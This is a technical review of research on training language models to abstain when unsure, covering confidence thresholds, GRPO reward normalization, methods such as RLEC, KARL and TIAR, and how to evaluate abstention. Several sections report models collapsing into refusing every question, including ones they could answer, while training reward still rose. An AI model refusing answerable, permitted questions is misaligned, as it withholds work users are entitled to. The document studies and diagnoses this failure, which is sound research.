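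*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) found that models refused too rarely under some scoring rules and too often under others. When a correct answer earned nothing and an error lost a point, refusing was always the best choice, but the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. They also refused some questions when even a random guess had a positive expected score.

There is better evidence that models can follow a threshold when the prompt spells out the procedure. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions adapted from SimpleQA. They first measured the models' confidence without letting them abstain. Later they told the models to choose an answer, rate their confidence in it, and abstain if the rating was below a given threshold.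 The models used their confidence to apply the thresholds.

Kumaran and colleagues also changed Gemma's confidence directly. They compared its internal activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted the difference while the model was deciding. Gemma abstained less when they raised its confidence and more when they lowered it. They left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions, even when prompted to be cautious. Their results therefore apply to models that already abstain fairly often.

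Differences between the prompts may explain part of the disagreement. A model given only a penalty has to work out the threshold before comparing its confidence to it, whereas Kumaran and colleagues supplied the threshold and the order of the steps (own remark).

### Why an internal signal may fail to produce an abstention

A model can also answer even when it has information that should make it abstain. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, using ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from five families. They asked the models questions with no known answer and reading questions that lacked the necessary information.

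Before a model writes its first token, it scores every possible token. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that could begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that could begin an abstention, such as "I don't know". The sign of this margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions they could not answer. But it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

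The researchers then looked for the components of each network that affect the margin most, which were typically about 5% of those they examined. Components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

Strengthening the abstention components by up to three times reduced wrongful answers from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions, but raised wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5% of answerable ones. A higher threshold would have roughly the same effect (own remark). A small classifier that read the same components made the right decision 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's own margin, and reduced wrongful abstentions to 12.7%.

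Nguyen and colleagues tested neither stated penalties nor wrong answers to answerable questions. Their findings suggest that a warning in the prompt might fail because it strengthens a signal that arrives too late to change the decision (own remark). The findings don't show that this limit is permanent, since training can change the components involved.

### Three ways to train for any threshold

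Wu, Liu and colleagues wanted a single model that would adapt to any threshold. Their first strategy, explicit risk thresholding, used the method described earlier, telling the model the scoring rule and varying the threshold t at random. The model, trained with GRPO, largely failed to adjust to t and still made errors at t = 1, where it should have answered only if certain.

In their second strategy, the model reported its confidence c, and a program abstained when c was below the threshold t. Training then no longer depended on the model responding to a number in the prompt.

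The third strategy used the critic, a second network that PPO trains alongside the model to predict the reward a response will receive. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, this prediction estimates q. Wu and colleagues used the critic's prediction at the end of the response as the confidence, so the model didn't have to write a number.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on competition mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, and on SimpleQA. In the table, "ranking" is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

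| | Accuracy, BeyondAIME | Ranking, BeyondAIME | Calibration error, BeyondAIME | Calibration error, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Binary reward | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.56 | – |
| Confidence report | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Critic | 38.7% | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Both of the later strategies improved the model's confidence estimates without lowering accuracy. On BeyondAIME, the small model ranked its own answers better than GPT-5 ranked its own, although it solved far fewer problems. The critic was the best calibrated on that test but did worse than the confidence report on factual questions, which were unlike its training data. The trained model was right only 6% of the time on SimpleQA, so its calibration error of 0.46 means it was still far too confident about facts.

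### How a threshold can disappear during training

Wu and colleagues blamed the failure of their first strategy on the noise from changing thresholds. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, another ByteDance team (He, He and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that GRPO removes most of the information about the threshold when it divides by the standard deviation.

In this example, a group of eight responses contains four errors and four abstentions. An abstention scores 0 and an error scores −λ. The table shows the advantage of each at two thresholds, calculated for this report.

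| Threshold t | Penalty λ | After subtracting the mean | After also dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 / +0.5 | −1 / +1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4.5 / +4.5 | −1 / +1 |

After the division, an error has the same effect on training at both thresholds. This happens in every group with only two different rewards. For example, a group with four correct answers and four abstentions pushes the model towards answering, with advantages of ±0.5 before the division and ±1 after it. At t = 0.9, the push away from errors should be nine times as strong as this push towards answering, but the division makes them equal.

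Only groups that mix correct answers, errors and abstentions keep some information about the size of the penalty, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Doubling the group size to 16 did not solve the problem.

Simply leaving out the division creates another one. Because the penalty rises so steeply as t approaches 1, a few examples with high thresholds can dominate the update and make training unstable. He and colleagues therefore multiply all three rewards by (1 − t)^b:

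- correct answer: (1 − t)^b
- abstention: 0
- error: −t(1 − t)^(b − 1)

With b = 0, this is the original reward. With b = 1, it is 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for an error, so no reward exceeds 1 in size. The expected reward for answering is (1 − t)^(b − 1) × (q − t), which is positive exactly when q is above t, whatever b is. The paper's method, RLEC, raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, which gives the model a strong signal about the threshold early on and smaller, steadier updates later.

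### What RLEC achieved

He and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions. They prompted the models to answer only if their confidence was at least a threshold t, and otherwise to write "I am not sure". They set t to 0 for a tenth of the examples and to a random value between 0 and 0.9 for the rest.

On eight tests of mathematics, science and factual knowledge, raising t from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the 4B model's average abstention rate from about 19% to 49%. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. Changing t had little effect on models trained with binary reward, a fixed penalty or Wu and colleagues' first strategy. When He and colleagues restored the division by the standard deviation in RLEC, the model behaved much the same at every threshold, which strongly supports their diagnosis.

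The role of b is less clear. With b fixed at 1, the model again failed to distinguish the thresholds during training. With b fixed at 0.5, it learned to do so late, but its final average score was slightly better than with the gradual increase. He and colleagues preferred the gradual increase because it preserved accuracy better.

The paper also compares RLEC with RLCR, which rewards both correctness and an honest confidence report. For RLCR, a program abstained whenever the reported confidence c was below the threshold t. A correct answer scores 1 − t, an error −t and an abstention 0, and the table shows the average score over ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9 and the eight tests. Accuracy is measured with abstention switched off.

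| Training | Accuracy, 4B | Score, 4B | Accuracy, 30B | Score, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | 47.1% | 0.072 | 52.3% | 0.088 |
| RLCR with a cut-off | 46.4% | 0.173 | 52.1% | 0.146 |
| RLEC | 46.6% | 0.153 | 52.4% | 0.188 |

RLCR and RLEC both score well above binary reward with almost no loss of accuracy. RLCR is ahead with the 4B model and RLEC with the 30B model. By this report's own arithmetic, nearly all of RLEC's lead at 30B comes from two factual tests, SimpleQA-Verified and AA-Omniscience, on which RLCR did better at 4B. He and colleagues trained each version only once, so the order could change in another run.

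They also measured how far accuracy fell short of the requested threshold, and RLEC did better at both model sizes. But at 4B the comparison depends on how they treat a model that abstains on everything. They count its accuracy as 0, so at t = 0.9 it gets the maximum shortfall of 0.9, which adds 0.09 to the average over ten thresholds. RLCR's average shortfall is exactly 0.090 on four of the eight tests, as it would be if the model met every lower threshold and gave no answers at 0.9 (own arithmetic). In that case, the measure would be counting an honest refusal to answer as a serious failure.

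A model that responds to the threshold can still be less accurate than the threshold requires. At t = 0.9, the 4B model's answers were right only 81% of the time on average. On SimpleQA-Verified, the 30B model's accuracy was on average 0.37 below the requested level, almost the same as with binary reward. Both RLEC models scored below zero on that test, so they would have done better by always abstaining. The threshold works better on mathematics, where the model can look for mistakes in its reasoning, than on facts it has never learned.

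He and colleagues varied the threshold t in steps of 0.01 on AIME mathematics problems. As t rose, abstentions increased steadily, and wrong answers decreased much faster than correct ones. The trend continued up to t = 0.95, beyond the highest threshold used in training. This is good evidence against Mohamadi, Wang and Li's view that a single model lacks the capacity to adapt to every error penalty.

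### When nobody states a threshold

Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely say how sure they want a model to be, and note that tests without stated scoring are closer to real use. Such tests could also measure whether a model can judge for itself how harmful an error would be, if the designer scores each question according to its real stakes.

A company that builds a product on a model can partly solve this by putting a threshold in its instructions to the model. A medical service might choose 0.95 and a quiz app 0, and their users would never see the number. A fixed threshold doesn't help a general assistant that gets both kinds of question in one conversation. The assistant would need a sensible default or have to work out the stakes from the request (own remark).

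RLEC's training prompts always included a threshold, so a model could learn to admit failure only when a prompt includes one, and to guess otherwise. A designer could guard against this by leaving the threshold out of some training prompts and scoring those with a moderate default penalty, then testing the model on ordinary requests (own remark).

### A stated threshold or an external cut-off

He and colleagues show that RLEC with b = 1 rewards the same score as RLCR, but RLEC samples one threshold at a time, while RLCR's reward covers all thresholds at once.

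An external cut-off is easier to control than a stated threshold. The program applies the rule exactly, so raising t can never turn an abstention into an answer, and one response can serve readers with different needs. With a stated threshold, the model has to write a new response for each t, and it may by chance answer at 0.8 after abstaining at 0.7 (own remark).

A cut-off can also apply to parts of a response. Wu and colleagues trained a model to attach a confidence value to each step of a mathematical solution, but based its reward only on the final answer. A program could then highlight the steps whose confidence falls below the cut-off. On BeyondAIME, the chance that a correct step had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.62 to 0.79.

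The weakness of a cut-off is that it depends on the confidence numbers the model writes. The RLCR model of He and colleagues reported confidence only in steps of 0.1, so cut-offs of 0.75 and 0.8 led to the same decisions. RLEC could respond to smaller differences and reach lower coverage, with fewer errors among the answers it gave. At the same coverage, though, the two methods had about the same error rate.

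A stated threshold may have another advantage on long tasks. Because the prompt gives the penalty for errors before the model starts, the model could spend more time checking its work when the penalty is high. He and colleagues did not test this, and the penalty in their prompts affected only whether the model answered. For a model without special training, Wang and colleagues' results favor the external cut-off, because the models' reported confidence was a better guide to when to abstain than their own decisions were.

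## Why training can end in refusing everything, and how to prevent it

Under a well-chosen penalty, a rational model refuses only the questions it would probably get wrong, but some trained models refuse far more. When Jha and colleagues set the threshold at 0.65, Granite-3.3-2B abstained on every medical exam question, although it had answered 47% of them correctly before training. According to Che and colleagues, this can happen because training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps, rather than comparing the expected scores of answering and abstaining on each question as a rational agent would. These steps can lead the model to abstain on questions it can answer, and it then gets almost no signal to start answering again.

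### Two forces that fade together

Suppose a model begins each response by choosing to answer or abstain, and let p be the probability that it answers. The network computes an internal score v and sets p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), so a small change in v hardly changes p when p is close to 0 or 1.

Answering has an expected reward of m = q − (1 − q)λ and abstaining earns 0, so the average reward on the question is pm. The reward therefore pushes v with a force of

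p(1 − p) × m.

Developers often add a second force, a penalty on the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the model and its starting version. They expect it to keep the model from drifting too far. If the penalty has weight β and the starting score was v₀, it pulls v back with a force of

p(1 − p) × β(v₀ − v).

Both forces contain the factor p(1 − p), so both shrink toward zero as the model stops answering. The table shows this for a question with q = 0.95, where λ = 4.5, β = 0.01 and the starting model answered 99% of the time (own arithmetic).

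| Answer probability p | Push from the reward | Pull from the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.0009 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00007 | 0.00001 |

The model should clearly answer this question, and both forces push it toward answering, but at p = 0.0001 they are too weak to have much effect. In practice there is usually no reward signal, since only about one in 1,250 groups of eight responses would contain an answer (own arithmetic). In all the other groups, every response earns 0 and has an advantage of 0.

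The KL penalty for total refusal is also small. If the starting model answered with probability p₀, refusing every time incurs a penalty of β × ln(1/(1 − p₀)), or about 0.05 points in this example (own arithmetic). Che and colleagues show that a bonus for randomness, another common safeguard, fades in the same way. Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence would work better, because the penalty would then grow without limit as p approached 0, but standard training doesn't use that version.

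### Three conditions for collapse

In Che and colleagues' mathematical model, a collapse requires three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents it:

- Answering every question loses points on average. This happens when the average q is below the threshold t.
- The questions share parameters, and the signal that distinguishes them has a limited range. An update on one question then changes the model's behavior on others.
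- Abstention is an action that the model chooses during training.

Suppose 80% of the training questions are hard, with q = 0.25, and 20% are easy, with q = 0.95. At λ = 4.5, the threshold for answering is about 0.82. Answering a hard question loses 3.125 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.725. Weighted by their shares, the hard questions push the model away from answering about 17 times as strongly as the easy ones push it towards answering (own arithmetic). If every question had its own parameters, the model would learn to answer only the easy ones, but because the parameters are shared, the quickest way to reduce the losses is to answer every question less often.

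The average reward rises during this collapse. In the example, answering everything averages about −2.36 points per question, refusing everything averages 0, and answering only the easy questions averages 0.145. A model that goes from answering everything to refusing everything still gains 94% of the possible improvement (own arithmetic), so a developer who watches only the reward will think training is going well. Che and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the remaining loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training steps, which looks like an ordinary learning curve.

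The first condition may explain why Jha and colleagues' rewards led Granite, but not Qwen-3-4B, to refuse everything. Before training, Granite's accuracy was below the threshold and Qwen's was slightly above it.

Bottman and Oblomkov independently found a similar condition. They compared the model's success rate before training with the threshold set by the rewards, in seven setups that included an "I don't know" reward on grade-school mathematics. No run that started above the threshold collapsed. Some runs that started slightly below it also avoided collapse, because the model's attempts improved before it would have stopped making them.

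A test of this explanation replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded each attempt with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. The expected reward was the same at first, but better attempts no longer earned more. On the logic task described earlier, with the success rate at 95% of what the threshold required, all four runs with the real checker recovered and all four with the lottery collapsed.

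### The collapse in real models

Che and colleagues tested their theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions and a penalty of λ = 4.5. To meet the first condition, they used 80% hard questions and 20% that the model answered correctly at least 90% of the time. The model's first token had to be a symbol for either answering or refusing, so they could read the probability of answering directly. They did not divide the advantages by the standard deviation, so that step of GRPO could not have caused the result.

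In all three runs, the model's median probability of answering 500 easy questions held out from training fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. The model had not forgotten the answers, since it was still right 94 to 97% of the time when forced to answer.

Each run had a control trained with the same random numbers. The control kept the KL penalty on the hard questions but removed their reward signal. Its median answer probability on the easy questions was 1.000 at every check, which is strong evidence that the losses on hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones. At the end of training, the reward gradient was 0 in the collapsed models and the KL gradient was almost 0, as the theory predicts.

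A single run with Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within ten steps, although this model started out more cautious, answering only about half of the easy questions when it could abstain. Its median answer probability stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, then returned to 1.0 between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The average reached only 0.65, so the model was still refusing some questions it could answer. The theory allows for such a recovery because the few remaining answers come increasingly from questions that earn points, but recovery can take extremely long. The 1.5B models did not recover within 8,000 steps.

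These experiments show that the collapse can happen, but they don't measure how often it happens in ordinary training. They cover one model family, short questions, and mixtures built to lose points. They don't test models that write "I don't know" in their own words, at any point in a response. The proofs also assume a much simpler network than a real language model, in which the same parameters produce both answers and refusals.

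Many models would nevertheless meet the first condition on difficult factual questions. Che and colleagues note that when the AA-Omniscience leaderboard launched, at least 33 of its frontier models scored below zero with a penalty of λ = 1, meaning they were right on fewer than half of the questions they attempted. Assuming these models refuse whenever their confidence is below a fixed level, training them on such questions with this penalty would at first push them towards refusing more.

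### How GRPO replaces the penalty with 1

He and colleagues found that GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes most of the information about the error penalty. Che and colleagues work out what happens next, when answers have become rare. Take a group of eight responses with seven abstentions and one wrong answer:

- The rewards are −λ and seven zeros, with a mean of −λ/8.
- Subtracting the mean gives the wrong answer −7λ/8.
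- The standard deviation is λ√7/8.
- Dividing by it gives the wrong answer an advantage of −√7, or about −2.65.

The penalty has cancelled out. If the one answer is right, the same calculation gives +√7. The expected advantage of a lone answer is therefore

q√7 − (1 − q)√7 = (2q − 1)√7,

which is positive whenever q is above 0.5. A designer who set λ = 4.5 wanted the model to answer only above 0.82, but these groups train it as if λ were 1.

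When most groups contain several answers, the division changes how strongly training pushes the model but leaves the threshold roughly where the designer set it. On a question with q = 0.7 and λ = 4.5, training therefore discourages answers while they are common and encourages them once they are rare. If each question had its own parameters, the model would settle at a rate on the order of one answer per group. How often it answered would then depend on the group size, even though under the scoring rule it should never answer that question.

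To check this, Che and colleagues trained only a small answer-or-abstain component on top of a real model's frozen internal signal. Once answers fell below about one per group, the push was equally strong for penalties of 1, 4 and 9.

Some training systems discard groups in which every response earned the same reward and sample new groups. This doesn't help, because each training step is larger but needs more responses, so the model still moves the same average distance per response generated.

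Leaving out the division restores the size of the penalty. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes experiments that left it out for the same reason and gave a reward of 0.85 for "I don't know" on PopQA, a set of factual questions. A Qwen model graded against an answer key abstained on 38% of questions and got 16% wrong. With a lenient language model as the grader, it abstained on 17% and got 33% wrong. The change restored the effect of the abstention reward but could not correct for a faulty grader. It also doesn't prevent the collapse, since Che and colleagues' models collapsed without the division.

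### Why TruthRL kept answering

TruthRL used GRPO with the division and did not end in total refusal. Che and colleagues point out that TruthRL's penalty was already 1, so replacing it with 1 changed nothing. TruthRL's training questions may also not have met the first condition. Before training, the Llama model with retrieved documents was right on about 53% of the CRAG questions it attempted, by my calculation, which is slightly above the 50% threshold.

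Training with the same reward is less stable when the model starts below the threshold. Gao and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions, where the model was right on 41% of its attempts before training (own calculation). Accuracy dropped early in training at all three batch sizes they tried. At the smallest, 64, the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning.

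They call this the "abstention trap" and trace it to groups that contain only errors and abstentions. In such a group, an abstention gets a positive advantage whenever its reward is higher than an error's, however small the difference. Early in training, these were the most common of the groups that affect abstention, so the model learned to abstain before it learned to answer more questions correctly.

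### KARL: rewarding abstention when the whole group fails

Gao and colleagues designed KARL to keep models from learning to refuse everything. If at least one response in the group for a question is correct, correct answers earn 1, while errors and abstentions both earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 and errors earn −1. The group thus tests whether the model can currently answer the question, and the result can change as the model improves.

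Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use the KARL reward and the other half use a binary reward, which gives no signal in groups containing only errors and abstentions. This mix lets the model become more accurate without losing the ability to abstain. In the second stage, all questions use the KARL reward.

The table compares KARL with TruthRL's three-way reward on NaturalQuestions. The last two columns, calculated for this report, show the average score per question at two penalties.

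| Model and reward | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, three-way | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 0.26 | −0.07 |
| Qwen, three-way | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 0.02 | −0.46 |

KARL keeps many more correct answers, but it also makes more errors. At λ = 1 it scores better for Llama and worse for Qwen, and at λ = 3 it scores worse for both. Gao and colleagues report a clear win for KARL on both models because they use a different measure. Their measure gives a score of 0 both to a model that always abstains and to one that is always wrong.

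KARL doesn't let the designer choose a threshold. If a group contains k attempts and at least one abstention, the attempts have a higher average reward than the abstentions when

q > (1 − q)^k.

The effective threshold is 0.5 with one attempt, about 0.32 with three and about 0.20 with seven. These values are our own derivation and apply before the division by the standard deviation. KARL therefore suits tasks where a missing answer does about as much harm as a wrong one, but not tasks that need a threshold of 0.9.

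The first stage is important. When Gao and colleagues skipped it and used the KARL reward from the start, Llama's share of correct answers was 36.0%, close to the three-way result. The KARL reward can't fix a model that already refuses everything, because all the abstentions in a group earn the same reward and none has an advantage.

### TIAR changes the strength of the signal, not the threshold

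Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, also adjust training to the model's success rate. They start from the three-way reward with λ = 1 and compute the usual GRPO advantages. Then they add

s(1 − 2r)

to the advantage of each abstention, where r is the share of correct answers among the attempts in the group and s sets the strength of the adjustment.

The added term is positive when r is below 0.5, zero at 0.5 and negative above it. With λ = 1, the ordinary advantage of an abstention also changes sign at 0.5, so the added term does not move the threshold (own derivation).

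For example, a group with one correct answer, four errors and three abstentions has r = 0.2. Each abstention normally has an advantage of 0.54, to which TIAR adds 0.6 when s = 1, roughly doubling the push towards abstaining. With four correct answers and one error instead, an adjustment of the same size roughly doubles the push away from abstaining (own arithmetic). This could speed up learning, but if most of the questions are hard, it could also speed up a collapse into always abstaining (own remark). If every response in the group abstains, r is undefined and TIAR makes no adjustment, so it can't get a model that has stopped answering to start again.

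Pan and colleagues adjusted the advantage instead of the reward because a higher reward for abstaining on hard questions raises the group's average reward and so weakens the signal from the rare correct answers. When they tried the higher reward, average accuracy on AbstentionBench fell from 67.1% to 66.3%.

The evidence for TIAR is weak. Training lasted 20 steps on 656 questions, with one run per setting. TIAR beat the plain three-way reward on 17 of 31 datasets, using a measure that combines how many unanswerable questions a model declines with how often its refusals are justified. Setting the adjustment's strength to 0.3 gave worse results than no adjustment, which suggests that differences between runs may be as large as the effect. These runs did not collapse even with the plain reward, so they can't show whether TIAR prevents collapse.

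### Raising the threshold later

Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with rewards that favor attempts and tightening them once the model has improved. On a harder version of their logic task, they first rewarded the model only for valid proofs, then switched to a rule that its original success rate would not have justified. In all three runs, the model gave the honest verdict at least 67% of the time. Models trained under the final rule from the start fell to between 4% and 15%, and none was above 47% after 160 steps.

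For an abstention reward, the equivalent would be to start with t below the model's average q and raise t as accuracy improves. The first stage still has to preserve some abstentions, and Gao and colleagues found that binary reward alone did not do this. Even with a gradual schedule, if the model's average q never rises above the final threshold, the last stage again meets the first condition for collapse (own remark).

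### Taking abstention out of training

Che and colleagues recommend training the model to answer every question and report a confidence, which is scored, and applying the cut-off for refusing only after training. With the Brier score, training pushes the reported confidence c towards q, the probability that the answer is correct, with a gradient of 2(q − c). This gradient doesn't fade when the model becomes cautious. If the model reports 0 on a question with q = 0.95, the gradient is 1.9.

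The score must vary with the reported confidence across its whole range. In a simulation, Che and colleagues gave all reports below the threshold the same score, which left the rule proper but not strictly proper. The learned confidence then stuck at the threshold instead of settling at q.

In another simulation, with λ = 4.5, the best policy answered 46.9% of questions. A model trained with the penalty rule answered none, while one trained to report its confidence answered 44.2% and achieved 97% of the best possible score.

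They also trained the Qwen models this way, with enough extra reward for correct answers to discourage deliberate errors. Neither model collapsed. On easy questions, the 1.5B model's coverage rose from 47% to around 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7B model, in a single run, reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. The quality of the confidence reports is less certain, because their average squared errors of 0.22 and 0.05 are about what each model would get by always reporting its average accuracy, if the errors and accuracies were measured on the same questions (own arithmetic).

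A small added component read the models' confidence from their internal activations rather than from anything they wrote. A written number is again something the model samples, so its training signal could fade near 0, although this matters less for models that start out overconfident. Damani and colleagues' models did write their confidence, and they kept their accuracy and became better calibrated.

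A developer can also train for accuracy alone and fit a separate confidence estimator afterwards. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with TruthRL on three models and three sets of factual questions. It sets the estimator's cut-off so that both methods answer the same share of questions, then compares their error rates on the questions they answered.

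TruthRL did better than a cut-off applied to the original model because it gave better answers, which ordinary accuracy training can also provide. It was no better at choosing which questions to decline. About 84% of the questions it declined were ones the original model had got wrong, compared with nearly 85% for a cut-off based on how much the original model's sampled answers differed in meaning.

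Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the models with a reward for correctness only and fitted a small classifier to their internal activations. At equal coverage, the error rate was only 1.5 percentage points lower on average than with TruthRL, and it was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. But the classifier's cut-off stays adjustable, whereas TruthRL's coverage barely changed when Zhang and colleagues retrained it with different abstention rewards. Coverage changed more in Wei and colleagues' own experiments, so the size of the effect probably depends on the model and data.

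Accuracy training often made the models' own confidence signals less useful, so the classifier had to be refitted afterward. The method also produces a model that answers every question. Anyone who runs it without the classifier, as users of a downloadable model might, gets the guesses along with the good answers (own remark).

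## Checking that the model admits failure when it should

A rising training reward doesn't show that a model admits failure at the right times. In the runs by Che and colleagues, it rose while the models stopped answering questions they could still solve. A developer therefore has to choose a threshold t and test the finished model on new questions, in five steps:

1. Count the correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, treating a false claim of success as a wrong answer.
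2. Score the counts at several penalties, such as λ = 0, 1, 3 and 9, and compare each score with 0, the score for always abstaining.
3. Vary the threshold, and plot the error rate among the answers against coverage, the share of questions the model answers.
4. Make the model answer the questions it declined, and check that its accuracy on them is below t.
5. Collect the answers it gave when it was only just confident enough, and check that about a share t of them are right.

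A person should also check a sample of the grades by hand. Terven and colleagues had one person review 150 responses, and the reviewer saw suggestions from ChatGPT but not the program's grades. The reviewer confirmed all 64 responses that the program had marked correct and all 24 abstentions, so the only clear mistakes were correct answers that the program had marked wrong. After the team corrected those grades, their trained selector's lead over the calibrated self-check on TriviaQA fell only slightly, from 0.0183 to 0.0180 points per question.

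### Two models and 1,000 questions

Suppose model A answers all 1,000 questions in a test and gets 600 right and 400 wrong. Model B answers 700, gets 560 right and 140 wrong, and declines the other 300. The table gives their average scores, calculated for this report.

| Penalty λ | Threshold t | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.154 | 0.133 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
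| 3 | 0.75 | −0.60 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.00 | −0.70 |

A scores higher on accuracy, but B scores higher with a penalty of 1. They tie when 600 − 400λ = 560 − 140λ, which gives λ = 40/260, or about 0.154. This corresponds to a threshold of about 0.133.

If the two models give the same answers to the 700 questions that B attempts, A gets 40 of the other 300 right and 260 wrong. A is then right on 13.3% of the questions B declines, which is also the threshold at which the models tie. Answering those questions raises A's score only when t is below 13.3%. If the models give different answers to some of the 700, the tie also reflects any difference in their accuracy on those questions, so the tester has to make B itself answer the questions it declined.

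At λ = 9, both models score below one that declines everything. On Terven and colleagues' scale, where a correct answer earns 1 − t and an error loses t, the average score equals

coverage × (accuracy among the answers − t).

A model therefore scores above 0 only if its answers are right more often than t. Model A meets this condition up to t = 0.6 and model B up to t = 0.8.

The plot of errors against coverage shows whether a model declines the questions it would get wrong or just declines often. If B would also get 600 right when made to answer everything, its error rate is 40% at full coverage and 20% at 70% coverage. Declining 300 questions at random would have left the error rate at about 40%. The same plot can compare two methods at equal coverage. At t = 0.65, Terven and colleagues' selector and self-check each answered about 40% of the TriviaQA questions, but 16.2% of the selector's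 answers were wrong and 23.0% of the self-check's were.

### Declined questions and borderline answers

A model admits failure too readily if it gets more than a share t of the questions it declined right when forced to answer them. Training that favoured admissions would have this effect. The clearest case is Che and colleagues' collapsed 1.5B models, which were almost always right when forced to answer the easy questions they had declined.

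GPT-5-mini passes this test. When Kalai and colleagues told it that only correct answers would earn credit, it answered more questions, and about 9% of the additional answers were right. Admitting failure on those questions was therefore justified on average for any threshold above 0.09. The same calculation gives about 27% for Claude Opus 4.5, assuming that it answered every question when told to guess (own arithmetic). These estimates come from comparing totals across separate runs, so a more careful test would check the forced answer to each declined question.

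The average can also hide unnecessary admissions. If a model declines 300 questions, and would get 5% right on 200 of them and 90% right on the other 100, the average is 33% (own arithmetic). That looks fine at t = 0.75, but the model should have answered those 100 questions. Splitting the declined questions by topic or reported confidence can reveal such cases.

A tester can check whether the model answers too readily by looking at answers given with confidence near the threshold t. For t = 0.75, the tester can collect answers with a reported confidence between 0.70 and 0.80. If the model doesn't report its confidence, the tester can state the threshold in the prompt and collect the answers the model gives at 0.70 but withholds at 0.80. In either case, about three-quarters of the answers should be right. If fewer are, the model is answering when it should admit failure, as it would if its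 training punished it for admitting failure.

The accuracy of all the answers together is a weaker check. If 100 of model B's answers are borderline and only 50 of those are right, 80% of its answers are still right overall, which is above the threshold. But declining those 100 questions would raise its score at λ = 3 from 0.14 to 0.24 (own arithmetic). GPT-5-mini fails even this check at t = 0.5. When it wasn't told the scoring rule, only 43% of its answers were right, so it answered too often even though its admissions were justified.

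A model can fail both tests by declining questions it would get right and answering others it gets wrong. Changing the penalty won't fix this, because the model needs a better estimate of q. An overconfident model will answer too often even under a good rule, so failing one test doesn't prove that the rule is flawed. To check the rule itself, the designer has to calculate its threshold from the reward values and the grader's error rates.

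Both tests need many questions. If a model's borderline answers are right 75% of the time, a sample of 100 will usually contain between 66 and 84 right answers (own arithmetic). At t = 0.85, Terven and colleagues' self-check gave only two answers on TriviaQA, both right, and one on NQ-Open, which was wrong, so its error rates of 0% and 100% are very unreliable.

### Measures that mislead on their own

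Model A ranks first on accuracy because accuracy counts its 40 extra correct answers but not its 260 extra errors. Measuring accuracy only on the questions a model answers has the opposite problem, because a model could get 100% by answering one easy question and declining the rest.

A low expected calibration error doesn't show that a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. If model A reported 0.6 on every question, its calibration error would be zero, but a user with a threshold of 0.5 would accept all its answers, including the 400 wrong ones, and a user with a threshold of 0.75 would accept none (own remark). Kalai and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a model is always right but reports 0% confidence, so it has the worst possible calibration error without ever making a false statement.

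The result also depends on how the grader treats a response that states no confidence. The judge prompt for Humanity's Last Exam, reproduced in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, tells the judge to record 100% confidence in that case. The judge would therefore record a response of only "I don't know" as a wrong answer with 100% confidence (own remark).

Better confidence estimates don't guarantee a useful model. On NQ-Open, Terven and colleagues' selector scored lower than always abstaining would have, even though its confidence estimates were better than the original model's. It ranked a right answer above a wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 65% for the original model, and the average squared error of its calibrated confidence was 0.17, compared with 0.24.

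The abstention rate doesn't show which questions a model declines. If a model with A's knowledge declined 300 questions at random, it would have the same abstention rate as B but would score 0.14 at λ = 1 instead of 0.42 (own arithmetic).

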